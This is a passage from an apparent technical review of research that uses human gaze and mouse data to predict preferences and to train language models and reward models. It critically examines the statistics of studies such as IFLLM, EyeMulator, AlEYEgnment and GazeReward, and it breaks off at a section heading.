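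A second test predicted the students' own preferences, which is closer to what a developer needs. The researchers trained a small neural network on a language model's internal representation of each text, the text's summed surprisal, and one of four combinations of gaze features. On pairs where the student had a strong preference, accuracy rose from 60.1% without gaze to 63.9% with the best combination. All four combinations improved accuracy, by 3.1 to 3.8 points, and two of the gains were statistically significant (p = 0.039 and 0.046). Strong preferences made up about 30% of the data, or about 146 pairs, so the best gain amounts to five or six pairs. When the researchers included weak preferences and ties, the best gain was 1.2 points, from 50.5% to 51.7%.

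He and colleagues used cross-validation, but they describe no grouping by reader or text. With about 17 readers per text, a random split would put nearly every reader and text in both the training and test sets, so the results don't show whether the classifier would work for a new person or a new answer. The original labels, which came from other people, are also a strong baseline. They agreed with the students' preferences 80% of the time, which makes them a better predictor of a student's preference than the student's eye movements and the text combined.

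### IFLLM: responses side by side

Chang and colleagues tested preference prediction in a more realistic setting. Their dataset, IFLLM, includes 695 comparisons in which crowdworkers saw two responses side by side, along with other tasks that showed a single response. The 59 workers who remained after quality checks chose topics they wanted to learn about, asked at least three questions of their own about each, and received answers from widely used chatbots such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o Mini. Long responses overflowed their boxes, so workers had to scroll.

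The workers' preferences were hard to predict from the text alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked which response was better, agreed with them in only 53% of cases. The workers knew little about the topics, and the answers rarely contained obvious errors.

The researchers then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The features included how long each worker spent on each response, how far they got through it, and where in the text they were at different times. The researchers calculated the same features for the mouse. The table shows the accuracy of each reward model and how much the response quality of eight small language models improved after training on its predictions.

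| Source of preferences | Preference accuracy | Quality gain after DPO (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, small language model | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Random forest without mouse data | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Random forest without gaze data | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Random forest with both | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

Mouse data was more useful than webcam gaze. Adding gaze to it raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, and each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point. The two signals overlap on long responses, where people move the mouse to scroll as they read. On short responses, people often leave the mouse still, and the classifier relied more on gaze. Mouse tracking is also far easier to deploy, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) uses it to record how annotators read before they judge.

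The comparison with text is less clear than the table suggests, because the text-only model is a neural network and the others are random forests. There is no random forest trained only on response length. Some features also cover the whole session, including the time workers spent entering their ratings, so part of the signal may reflect what workers did after they had decided.

### Selecting features on the test data

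A more serious problem with the accuracies of the three random forests in the table is that the comparisons used for testing were also used to choose the features. Chang and colleagues started with about 140 measurements, including 80 that record the average position in the text during a short window of time. They trained a forest on all 695 comparisons, kept the 50 features that it relied on most, and only then ran the cross-validation.

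This can make useless features look informative. In any sample, some random measurements correlate with the labels by chance. If a researcher selects them using all the data, they also correlate with the labels in the test portion, because that portion influenced the selection. Suppose all 140 features were independent noise. By a rough calculation, keeping the 50 that correlate best with the labels and then cross-validating a simple weighted sum of them would give about 59% accuracy on 695 comparisons, although the true accuracy is 50%. Selecting the features separately within each training portion would give 50%.

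The inflation in IFLLM is probably smaller, because many of its features measure nearly the same thing. The paper also includes a forest that avoids the problem by using every feature. Its score of 60.7% is the safer estimate for gaze and mouse together. The score with selected features is 3.5 points higher, which may reflect a real benefit of removing noisy features, inflation from the selection, or both. The paper gives no equivalent figure for gaze alone.

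Even 60.7% may be slightly high for new users. The paper doesn't mention grouping the comparisons by worker or conversation when splitting them into training and test data. Each conversation used the same two chatbots throughout, so a worker who preferred one could give the same answer several times in a row, with some of those answers in the training data and others in the test data.

### What happened when models learned from the predictions

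The quality gains in the table come from a second experiment. Chang and colleagues trained eight language models with one to four billion parameters to imitate the collected responses, then applied DPO using each reward model's predictions. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' responses to 300 questions from before and after DPO. The gains have standard errors of about 0.05.

The largest gain, 0.35, came from mouse data without gaze. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, and gaze without mouse data gave 0.11, about the same as text. The paper's summary says that implicit feedback nearly triples the improvement from training, but this result involved no eye tracking. The researchers suspect that the forest with both signals fitted noise in the gaze data, which made the models worse at writing long responses.

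More accurate preferences did not always produce larger gains. The forest with both signals was the most accurate but produced barely half the gain of the one without gaze. The workers' own choices, which are correct by definition, produced a gain of only 0.11. Differences in training may explain some of this. For the predictions, the researchers used a variant of DPO that emphasises pairs where the reward model is confident. The workers' choices had no confidence scores, so they were used with ordinary DPO. The results therefore can't show that inferred preferences are better than stated ones.

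In a small human check, workers compared one of the eight models' responses to 30 questions and searched the internet to verify a claim in each. They scored the responses significantly higher overall after the model was trained with gaze and mouse data. Their factual accuracy ratings also rose, but not significantly. The check didn't include the reward models that used only gaze or only mouse data.

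### Preferences between images

*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze of 30 people as they made 1,800 choices between two AI-generated images, shown side by side, for the same prompt. On average, people looked at the image they chose for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13 seconds. A classifier that was not given the location of the last fixation predicted the choice with 68% accuracy when tested on people who were not in its training data. The last fixation alone predicted the choice with 76% accuracy.

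In the final second, people's gaze moved towards the image they chose, and they were looking at it in about 80% of cases when they pressed the key. They also switched between the images more often when they were unsure. The number of switches identified high-confidence choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common category.

Much of this signal depends on the reader making a choice. Someone reading a chatbot's answer for information usually has only one answer and no key to press, so their gaze can't settle on the response they prefer in the final second before choosing.

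### Whether a long look means approval

The studies give conflicting answers about what longer looking means.

| Study | Presentation | Measure | Longer looking goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathias and colleagues | One text at a time | Fixation durations | Low ratings |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | One after the other | Time per word | Rejection |
| He and colleagues | One after the other | Total fixation time | Low ratings |
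| He and colleagues | One after the other | Time per pixel | High ratings |
| Chang and colleagues | Side by side | Total time on each response | Liking |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues (images) | Side by side | Total time on each image | Choice |

The difference between time per word and total time could reconcile the two results. If someone reads a rejected response of 50 words at 270 milliseconds per word and a preferred response of 65 words at 260, the preferred response gets less time per word but more total time, 16.9 seconds against 13.5. Since the preferred responses in OASST-ETC were longer, its readers may well have spent more total time on them, as the workers in IFLLM did on responses they liked.

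GREAT doesn't fit this explanation, because its better texts took more time per pixel and less time in total, the reverse of the pattern in the other two datasets. Length could still account for this if the better texts in GREAT happened to be shorter, but then these measures would mainly reflect which texts the researchers selected.

Whether people saw the responses one at a time or together explains the table better. When people read one text at a time, their reading time depends largely on how hard the text is. When two options are on the screen, looking at one means not looking at the other, and people tend to return to the one they are about to choose. This difference accounts for every row except time per pixel in GREAT.

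The single-response part of IFLLM offers a way to test this, because workers saw one response at a time and said whether they preferred it to the previous one. If presentation explains the conflict, the link between looking time and liking should weaken or reverse in this setting. Chang and colleagues don't report that link, but anyone could check it in the published data. A random forest using both gaze and mouse data predicted workers' preferences with 62.9% accuracy over 248 comparisons, compared with 52.4% for text. The signal for a single response is weak in any case, since the same kinds of features explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings from 1 to 5.

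A third possibility is that people look longer at what they like when they are free to stop. In IFLLM, workers were more likely to prefer a response the further they had read into it, and some workers barely read certain responses, so their total reading time partly reflects whether they chose to continue. Participants in the two laboratory studies of AI responses had less reason to stop halfway, because the texts were short enough to fit on one screen and participants knew they would have to judge them.

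The studies also differ in whose preferences they used as labels. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues and the first analysis by He and colleagues used other people's preferences, while the side-by-side studies used the participants' own. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Mathias and colleagues used their readers' own ratings and still found that readers looked longest at the lowest-rated texts.

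No study varied one of these conditions while holding the others fixed. A direct test would show the same people comparable pairs in both layouts, record their own preferences, and report time per word and total time while controlling for length. Until someone runs it, a classifier trained on data from one interface can't safely be used in another. For example, a classifier that had learned to treat more time per word as approval would choose the rejected response in about 58% of pairs for readers like those in OASST-ETC.

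## Training language models to weight words as readers do

Some training methods use reading times to teach a language model which words to give more weight. They assume that readers spend longer on words that matter more, but make no assumption about whether a long look means approval. The judgment of the text usually comes from a separate source, such as a label or a reward model.

### Attention and how to supervise it

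A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention updates each token's list using the lists of other tokens. The model scores how relevant the other tokens are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the lists in those proportions. In "The soup was cold, so the cook reheated it", the model may give "soup" a large weight when it updates "it". A modern model repeats this in dozens of layers, each with many sets of weights, so it has no single ranking of words by importance.

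Attention supervision pushes some of these weights towards human reading times. The developer first divides each word's reading time $t_i$ by the total for the text, so that the results also add up to 1, and then adds a penalty to the training loss. A simple version is:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i (a_i - h_i)^2, \qquad h_i = \frac{t_i}{\sum_j t_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's attention to word $i$, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reading times count.

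Suppose a model has to decide whether a review ending in "not very good" is positive. A reader spends 300, 200 and 500 milliseconds on the three words, so $h$ is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The model's attention is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The squared differences are 0.04, 0 and 0.04, and with $\lambda$ = 0.5 they add 0.04 to the loss. Training can reduce this penalty by moving attention from "good" to "not", which should help the model classify the review correctly.

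But readers skip most three-letter words. If this reader had skipped "not", the word's target would be 0, and the same penalty would train the model to attend less to the word that reverses the meaning. Averaging over many readers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because average reading times still depend heavily on word length and frequency. A developer can compute both without an eye tracker, so a fair test of attention supervision also needs a version whose weights don't come from gaze.

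### From sentiment analysis to computer code

In *Sequence Classification with Human Attention*, Barrett, Bingel and colleagues (2018) used existing eye-tracking data to supervise attention in recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model that processes text one word at a time. Learning where to attend normally takes a lot of data, and the eye-tracking data was meant to make up for a shortage. The researchers report substantial improvements in sentiment analysis and in detecting grammatical errors and abusive language.

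Later researchers used gaze in tasks where the model writes text. In their survey, Jakobi and colleagues credit Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) with improvements in paraphrasing and shortening sentences. They also describe a different method, which rearranges the input to follow a scanpath. For the garden-path sentence about the soup, a model would receive "When cook stirred soup boiled boiled stirred soup boiled over", with skipped words missing and reread words repeated.

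In *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Language Models with Gaze Supervision*, Deng, Prasse and colleagues (2024) attached a gaze module to models that had already learned from large amounts of text. They did this during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, and added a second loss to the usual one. Jakobi and colleagues list this work among the studies that improved results on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests.

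In *EyeMulator*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to models that write code. They used recordings of 27 programmers reading and writing Java, and counted how often the programmers looked at each kind of code element. The estimated chance that a programmer looks at a loop, for example, is 62%. The researchers also counted how often the programmers' gaze moved from one kind of element to another, such as from a function declaration to a variable declaration.

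These statistics let the researchers simulate gaze on code that nobody had read with an eye tracker. Each token $j$ in the training code gets a weight:

$$w_j = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{\log(\text{freq}_j + 2)} + \theta_j$$

The first term in a token's weight is a constant, the second is higher for rare code elements, and the third, the only one that comes from gaze, is the estimated chance that a reader looks at the token. Training multiplies the penalty for getting a token wrong by that token's weight. A second loss, adapted from DPO, treats the tokens on a simulated scanpath as preferred and the remaining tokens as rejected.

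Zhang and colleagues tested six models with one to three billion parameters on completing code, translating it from Java to C#, and summarising it in English. With two training set sizes, this made 36 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, and EyeMulator did better in all of them. But the paper reports a selected run for each comparison, which favours EyeMulator if the researchers tried more versions of it than of the baseline.

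A test with random weights gives a better idea of what gaze contributed. The table shows how often a small Llama model's code completions exactly matched the reference answer.

| Training | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.9% |
| EyeMulator without the gaze-based weights for code elements | 83.7% |
| EyeMulator with random weights | 84.4% |
| Full EyeMulator | 85.1% |

Random weights produced about three quarters of the improvement. The remaining 0.8 points amount to 10 of the 1,318 test examples.

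Random weights did much worse in the paper's other tests of this kind. When a DeepSeek model translated code, it scored 52.4% with random weights and 65.7% with the full method. But ordinary fine-tuning scored 66.9% on the same task in the main comparison, so the full method's lead over random weights there doesn't show that gaze helps.

Some of the gains are also implausibly large. One model's exact matches in code completion rose from 73.7% to 98.9% after training on only 200 examples. Code can usually continue in more than one way, so a nearly perfect score from a small model suggests a flaw in the test, such as answers leaking into the prompts. The training also did not noticeably change where the Llama model attended. Its average focus, one of the paper's measures of attention, was 0.80347 after ordinary fine-tuning for code completion and 0.80345 after EyeMulator.

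### How closely model attention follows reading times

Supervising models' attention would add little if they already attended to the words that readers look at longest. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues measured this overlap using the gaze recordings in OASST-ETC, their dataset of people comparing pairs of responses. For each response, they ranked the words by reading time and by the attention each word received from the rest of the text, then correlated the two rankings. They averaged these correlations for each model.

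The comparison covered encoders such as BERT, which process the whole text at once, and decoders such as Llama, the kind of model behind chatbots, which use only the words so far.

- Encoders matched readers better than decoders did, and BERT models did better than RoBERTa models. Size made little difference.
- Llama 3 and 3.1 matched readers less well than Llama 2, although they had trained on more text.
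- Training to follow instructions did not help. The basic version of Llama 3.1 generally matched readers better than the instruction-tuned version or a reward model built on it.
- Three reward models matched readers better when they received the prompt along with the response, as the readers had.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that encoders do better because using context from both directions is closer to how people read. The way they measured attention may also contribute. In a decoder, a word can receive attention only from itself and later words. The first word of a 50-word response can therefore receive attention from 50 positions and the last word from only one, which favours early words whether or not readers focus on them.

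Word length may explain part of the correlations too. The researchers added up the attention on all the tokens in a word, so a long word that the model splits into three tokens tends to get a higher total than a short one. Readers also spent more time on longer words in this dataset, with a correlation of 0.43. Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times the size of Llama 2's, so it splits fewer words, and this alone could lower its correlation with reading times.

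The recordings also limit the correlations. Participants skipped about half the words, and one reader's data provides no way to rank the skipped words. The correlations were higher for responses that three people had read, whose averaged reading times are less noisy. For each model, the researchers used the layer that matched readers best, which makes every model seem somewhat closer to readers than a layer chosen in advance would.

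The result for newer Llama models fits the pattern seen with surprisal. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) cites several other studies in which better language models were not necessarily better at predicting reading times. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), the best predictions come from models that behave like n-gram models, which predict the next word from only the previous few words.

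In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to make their surprisal a better predictor of reading times. This worked, but the models became worse at predicting new text and at other language tasks. Barrett and colleagues' improvements are consistent with this, since gaze can help a small model with one narrow task even if matching readers on every word makes a general model worse. A developer of a strong model still has little reason to expect that making it match readers more closely will make it more capable.

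### Gaze in preference training

DPO can use gaze data either to decide which response counts as preferred or to change how strongly training pushes the preferred and rejected responses apart.

Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, took the first approach. They constructed preference pairs from eye-tracking data, then trained a language model with DPO to write text with a chosen sentiment. They conclude that eye tracking can be a valuable signal for tuning language models. Because gaze supplies the label in this design, misinterpreting it trains the model to prefer the wrong text in a pair. Sentiment is usually evident from the words, so a text classifier could supply similar labels without a human reader.

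Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, tried the same kind of task with brain signals. They used existing EEG recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews, and trained a Llama model to score positive sentences above neutral and negative ones. From the text alone, the model ordered 79.3% of pairs correctly. Adding the EEG signals raised this to 82.9%, while adding random noise of the same size, as a control, lowered it to 75.4%.

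Harada and Oseki then used the scores as labels for DPO, and the resulting model wrote positive reviews about as well as one trained on human ratings. But the correct answers for the scoring model came from an existing sentiment dataset, not from the 12 readers, who were trying to work out the sentiment too. The experiment shows that brain signals can help identify what a text expresses, which is different from what a reader thinks of it.

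Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, took the second approach. An ordinary preference label doesn't record how much better one response is, and they used gaze to supply that missing strength. Their task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They had recordings of 38 people reading 153 pairs of sentences, with each person seeing only one sentence of each pair. The label still determines which sentence is right, and gaze enters through an extra term:

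$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \cdot \cos(h_1, h_0) \cdot \lVert g_1 - g_0 \rVert$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the model's internal representations of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. $g_1$ and $g_0$ are lists of gaze measures, such as the number of fixations and total fixation duration, and $\lVert g_1 - g_0 \rVert$ is the distance between them. If the cosine is 0.9, a distance of 2 gives a penalty of 1.8 (before multiplying by $\alpha$), and a distance of 0.5 gives 0.45. The more differently people read the two sentences, the harder training pushes their representations apart.

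The researchers used 20 random combinations of readers for each sentence pair to train a version of Mistral 7B, an open language model. They then asked it whether single new sentences were grammatical, without giving it any gaze data. The table shows each version's accuracy, averaged over three training runs for all but the untrained model.

| Training | Sentences similar to the training data | Less similar sentences |
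|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO without gaze | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO with the cosine term but no gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| DPO with recorded gaze | 80.2% | 79.3% |
| DPO with recorded gaze, averaged over readers | 79.8% | 78.2% |

Recorded gaze added 4 to 6 points to the version with only the cosine term. Predicted gaze helped much less. Bondar and colleagues used a gaze model to simulate readers for another 30 pairs and added the simulated data to a version trained on averaged counts of eye movements. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 76.1% on similar sentences and rose from 73.1% to 73.5% on the others.

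The improvement may not come from what gaze reveals about grammar. The two gaze records in a combination always come from different people, so the distance between them partly reflects how differently those two people read. Averaging over readers should remove most of this noise, but it slightly lowered accuracy, possibly because it also reduced the training examples per sentence pair from 20 to one.

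The gaze distance also changes the overall strength of the extra term. If distances average 3, for instance, the term is on average three times as strong as in the version with no gaze. Shuffling the distances among the sentence pairs would separate these explanations, because it would keep the number of examples and the average strength but break the link between gaze and each sentence. If a model trained on shuffled distances did equally well, the gain would not come from how people read particular sentences.

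### Splitting one reward over many words

Because a reward model usually scores a whole response, the model in training has to find out by trial and error which words earned the score. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, split the score among the tokens instead, giving more to those that people would look at longer. No one read the responses. A small model predicted total reading time from the text. If $R$ is the reward for the response and $t_i$ the predicted reading time of token $i$, the token's reward is:

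$$r_i = R \cdot \frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}$$

The exponential makes the split depend strongly on the units. Suppose a response has three tokens with predicted reading times of 200, 250 and 300 milliseconds, and a reward of 3.

| Unit of reading time | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds (0.2, 0.25, 0.3) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Tenths of a second (2, 2.5, 3) | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
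| Milliseconds (200, 250, 300) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

The same reading times can therefore produce a nearly even split or give everything to one token.

Galliamov and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with a reward model that takes predicted gaze as an extra input. They trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran each version three times. They scored the results with a reward model they had not used in training.

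| Method | LLaMA: steps to converge | LLaMA: final score | Mistral: steps to converge | Mistral: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 53 | 1.21 ± 0.15 |
| Reward model with predicted gaze | 28 | 1.19 ± 0.10 | 29 | 1.10 ± 0.31 |
| Reward split by predicted gaze | 22 | 1.22 ± 0.12 | 31 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |

Both gaze methods reached their final scores about 1.5 to 1.9 times faster than training without gaze, but the final scores were nearly the same. With a different algorithm, GRPO, training was about 1.3 times faster. The scores are only a rough guide to quality, because the reward model that produced them picks the preferred response in 69% of pairs in the dataset used for LLaMA, and no people judged the outputs.

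The speed-up from splitting the reward may have little to do with gaze. Galliamov and colleagues built on work by Chan and colleagues (2024), who split rewards according to the reward model's own attention and also found that training sped up. Any split gives the model feedback on individual tokens instead of one score for the whole response. An even split would show how much of the benefit comes from this alone, but the comparison doesn't include one.

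Galliamov and colleagues suggest that predicted gaze helps by directing reward to informative words. In their averages by part of speech, verbs score 0.27 and nouns 0.23, while numbers and words like "the" score 0.04. But their verb category combines six grammatical tags and their noun category four, and the scores look like sums over these tags instead of averages. Dividing by the number of tags gives 0.045 for verbs and 0.057 for nouns, close to the 0.044 for numbers. If the scores are sums, predicted gaze hardly favours informative words, and if the formula uses reading times on this scale, it splits the reward almost evenly among words.

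Even an ideal split can't correct the reward, because the shares add up to 1 and the tokens' rewards therefore always add up to $R$. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 3 points to the false answer "The Suez Canal opened in 1859". Predicted reading times determine how the points are divided between words such as "1859" and "canal", but the answer still gets 3 points in total. A larger share for the date would reinforce the error more directly.

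In attention supervision, EyeMulator and AlEYEgnment, gaze influences how much each word or sentence pair counts, but the right answer comes from a sentiment label, a reference program or a grammar label. *The Pupil Becomes the Master* uses gaze to construct its preference pairs, but its goal is to control sentiment, not accuracy. These methods can teach a model which words matter to readers, but not whether a statement is true.

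## Reward models that use predicted gaze

Predicted gaze can also be an input to the reward model, where it may change which response the model scores higher. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues presented this design, GazeReward, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. It needs no eye tracker because a separate model predicts how long people would look at each word. Adding these predictions raised preference accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on one dataset and 9 on another. But the predictions come from text that the reward model already has, so it is unclear why they improved accuracy.

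### How GazeReward computes a reward

1. A gaze predictor takes the prompt and response as input and returns reading measures for each token. Its weights stay frozen throughout.
2. The predictor and the reward model split words into different tokens, so software converts the measures from one set of tokens to the other. For "astrophotography", one predictor gives its three tokens values of 11.23, 11.49 and 10.16. The software adds these up to 32.88 and gives each of the reward model's five tokens an equal share, 6.58.
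3. A small network, the projector, turns each token's measures into a vector as long as the reward model's own token vectors. It has about 530,000 trainable parameters.
4. GazeReward combines the gaze vectors with the text in one of two ways. GazeConcat places them in front of the text, between two markers. GazeAdd adds each gaze vector to the vector of the matching token.
5. The reward model processes the combined input and outputs a score. It learns from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula, as an ordinary reward model does.

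Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried two gaze predictors that other researchers had designed.

| | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Huang and Hollenstein (2023) | Li and Rudzicz (2021) |
| Parameters | 17.5 million | 125 million |
| Type | Small recurrent network | RoBERTa, with a new output layer |
| Output | Total reading time | First fixation duration, go-past time, total reading time, number of fixations, share of readers who fixate the word |
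| Readers in the training recordings | 73 | 114 |

None of these readers was judging a chatbot's answers. The first predictor outputs ranks rather than times in milliseconds. Its designers divided each reading time by the average for the set of recordings it came from, sorted the results into a fixed number of equal-sized groups, and replaced each result with its group's rank. The second predictor assigns a word's measures to the word's first token and zeros to the rest, so its output also marks where words begin.

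GazeConcat places gaze vectors before the text, which roughly doubles the length of the input. The researchers built their reward models from Llama and Mistral, which process input from left to right. With GazeConcat, these models process an outline of the whole exchange, including its length, before they reach the first word. The added vectors also give them more steps of computation, whatever the vectors contain.

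### Accuracy with and without predicted gaze

The researchers trained separate reward models on two datasets. OASST1, the OpenAssistant collection that also supplied the texts for OASST-ETC, provided 6,567 training pairs, each made of the two most distinct responses to a prompt. HelpSteer2 provided 5,938 pairs, in which the preferred response is the one people rated more helpful. They also used RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety, to test the models trained on OASST1.

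The table shows preference accuracy. The range covers every combination of predictor, measures and method that the researchers tried. They tried six combinations for each Llama model and three for Mistral, for which they could not run GazeAdd.

| Test set | Reward model | Without gaze | With predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 (416 pairs) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 68.9–70.2% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 68.3–71.5% |
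| | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 67.6–71.0% |
| HelpSteer2 (364 pairs) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 58.5–62.3% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 57.9–62.4% |
| | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 56.0–58.7% |
| RewardBench (2,985 pairs) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.9% | 54.9–58.4% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 50.9% | 52.5–58.5% |
| | Mistral 7B | 41.2% | 59.9–60.5% |

The paper's percentage gains are relative to the baseline, so it reports the rise from 53.3% to 62.4% as 17.0% rather than 9.1 percentage points. The best result in each row also overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers identified it on the test data. Averaged over all 15 combinations, predicted gaze added 3.8 points on OASST1 and 5.5 on HelpSteer2.

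The largest gains are on RewardBench, but two of the three baselines there score below 50%, the score for guessing. The Mistral baseline scored 41.2% on 2,985 pairs, almost ten standard errors below chance, so it had learned something from OASST1 that made it usually prefer the worse response on RewardBench. Reversing all its verdicts would give 58.8%. The best version with predicted gaze scored 60.5%, 19.3 points above the baseline but only 1.7 points above the reversed baseline. The improvement on RewardBench therefore mainly reflects how badly the baseline transferred.

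### Uncertainty in these figures

If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its score on $n$ test pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the baseline accuracy is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 416), or 2.3 percentage points, on OASST1 and √(0.54 × 0.46 / 364), or 2.6 points, on HelpSteer2. The 95% intervals therefore extend 4.6 and 5.1 points in each direction. The HelpSteer2 interval includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so the baseline of 53.3% is compatible with a model that had learned nothing about which responses people find more helpful.

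A comparison between two models is somewhat more precise when both are tested on the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. If they disagree on 20 to 30% of pairs, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 to 2.7 points on OASST1 and 2.3 to 2.9 on HelpSteer2. The average gain of 3.8 points on OASST1 is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The average gain of 5.5 points on HelpSteer2 is at about the usual threshold for significance, and the largest gain there, 9.1 points, is well above it.

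All 15 combinations beat their baselines on both datasets, but these results are not independent. The combinations share test pairs, and all combinations for one reward model share a baseline. If that baseline scored low by chance, every improvement measured against it would be inflated.

Training adds a second kind of chance variation, because the result depends on the random starting values and the order of the data. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained each version three times and report a spread often below one percentage point. For example, accuracy on OASST1 was 69.3 ± 0.6% for Llama 3 8B with GazeConcat and the first predictor. Another team later trained the same design six times and got almost the same average, 69.2%, but a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points.

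If the larger figure is right, three runs are too few to establish the gain. This design scored 3.8 points above a baseline that varied by 2.1 points. The standard error of that gain would be √((4.9² + 2.1²)/3), or 3.1 points, not counting the uncertainty from the small test set.

### Spreading reading times over neighbouring words

GazeReward credits each reading time only to the fixated word. In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) later spread each reading time over the neighbouring tokens before passing it to the projector. They based this on the perceptual span, which in English extends much further to the right of the fixated point than to the left.

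If $t_j$ is the predicted reading time of token $j$, the new value for token $i$ is

$$g_i = \sum_j t_j \, \frac{k_{j \to i}}{\sum_m k_{j \to m}}, \qquad k_{j \to i} = e^{-(i-j)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

The weight $k$ falls with distance along a bell curve of width $\sigma$. Tokens to the left and right have separate widths, which are trained jointly with the rest of the reward model. The division keeps the total reading time unchanged.

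On OASST1, the widths for Llama 3 8B with GazeConcat averaged 0.80 tokens to the left and 3.47 to the right. At these widths, about 19% of the reading time for a token in the middle of a long response stays on that token, 9% goes to earlier tokens, and 72% goes to later ones.

The table shows preference accuracy before and after spreading, with standard deviations over six training runs. Both columns use predicted gaze.

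| Dataset and method | Reward model | Original GazeReward | With spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1, GazeConcat | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 68.4 ± 3.9% | 74.7 ± 1.6% |
| OASST1, GazeConcat | Llama 3 8B | 69.2 ± 4.9% | 74.8 ± 1.3% |
| OASST1, GazeAdd | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 70.3 ± 1.3% | 71.9 ± 1.2% |
| OASST1, GazeAdd | Llama 3 8B | 69.3 ± 0.8% | 71.2 ± 1.2% |
| HelpSteer2, GazeConcat | Llama 3 8B | 59.5 ± 3.7% | 62.6 ± 1.7% |
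| UltraFeedback, GazeConcat | Llama 3 8B | 65.7 ± 2.1% | 74.2 ± 0.5% |

Spreading helped in every setting, and on OASST1 the gain with GazeConcat is unlikely to come from variation between training runs alone. But the baseline already includes predicted gaze, so the 5.6-point improvement for Llama 3 8B only shows the benefit of presenting it differently. The paper reports no text-only reward model trained in the same setup, so it is unknown whether the model would have scored below 74.8% without gaze.

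That comparison matters because the original GazeConcat models were unstable. A standard deviation of 4.9 around an average of 69.2% means that some runs probably ended in the low sixties and others in the mid-seventies. Lee and colleagues suspect that isolated high reading times make training sensitive to noise, and that spreading smooths them out. If so, part of the gain may come from reducing a problem that the gaze features caused, and leaving the features out would also remove that problem.

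Lee and colleagues also tested other ways of spreading, using Llama 3 8B and GazeConcat on OASST1.

| How the reading time is spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 69.2 ± 4.9% |
| Evenly, over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2 ± 1.2% |
| Bell curve with a fixed 1:4 ratio of left to right width | 71.5 ± 2.3% |
| Bell curve with one learned width for both sides | 74.2 ± 1.9% |
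| Bell curve with a learned width for each side | 74.8 ± 1.3% |

Learning the curve's width during training helped, but making the curve asymmetric had no clear benefit. The fixed 1:4 ratio, which copies the shape of the human perceptual span, did worse than a symmetric curve. Letting the two sides differ improved on the symmetric curve by only 0.6 points, well within the variation between runs.

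The learned widths are also weak evidence of human-like attention. The curve was wider on the right for OASST1 and UltraFeedback, as in human reading, but wider on the left for HelpSteer2 (3.18 tokens against 1.85). The right-hand widths also varied a lot between runs, averaging 3.47 with a standard deviation of 2.13. The curve's rank correlation with attention in OB1-reader, a computer model of human reading, was 0.91, but a symmetric curve of similar overall width reached 0.90.

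Spreading also makes the gaze data less specific. With widths of 0.80 and 3.47 tokens, less than a fifth of a token's new value typically comes from its own reading time, and most comes from the words before it. Spreading helped the reward models even though it blurs the information about which words hold a reader's gaze. This suggests that the models use something coarser, such as how long and unusual the words in a passage tend to be.

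### Who labelled UltraFeedback

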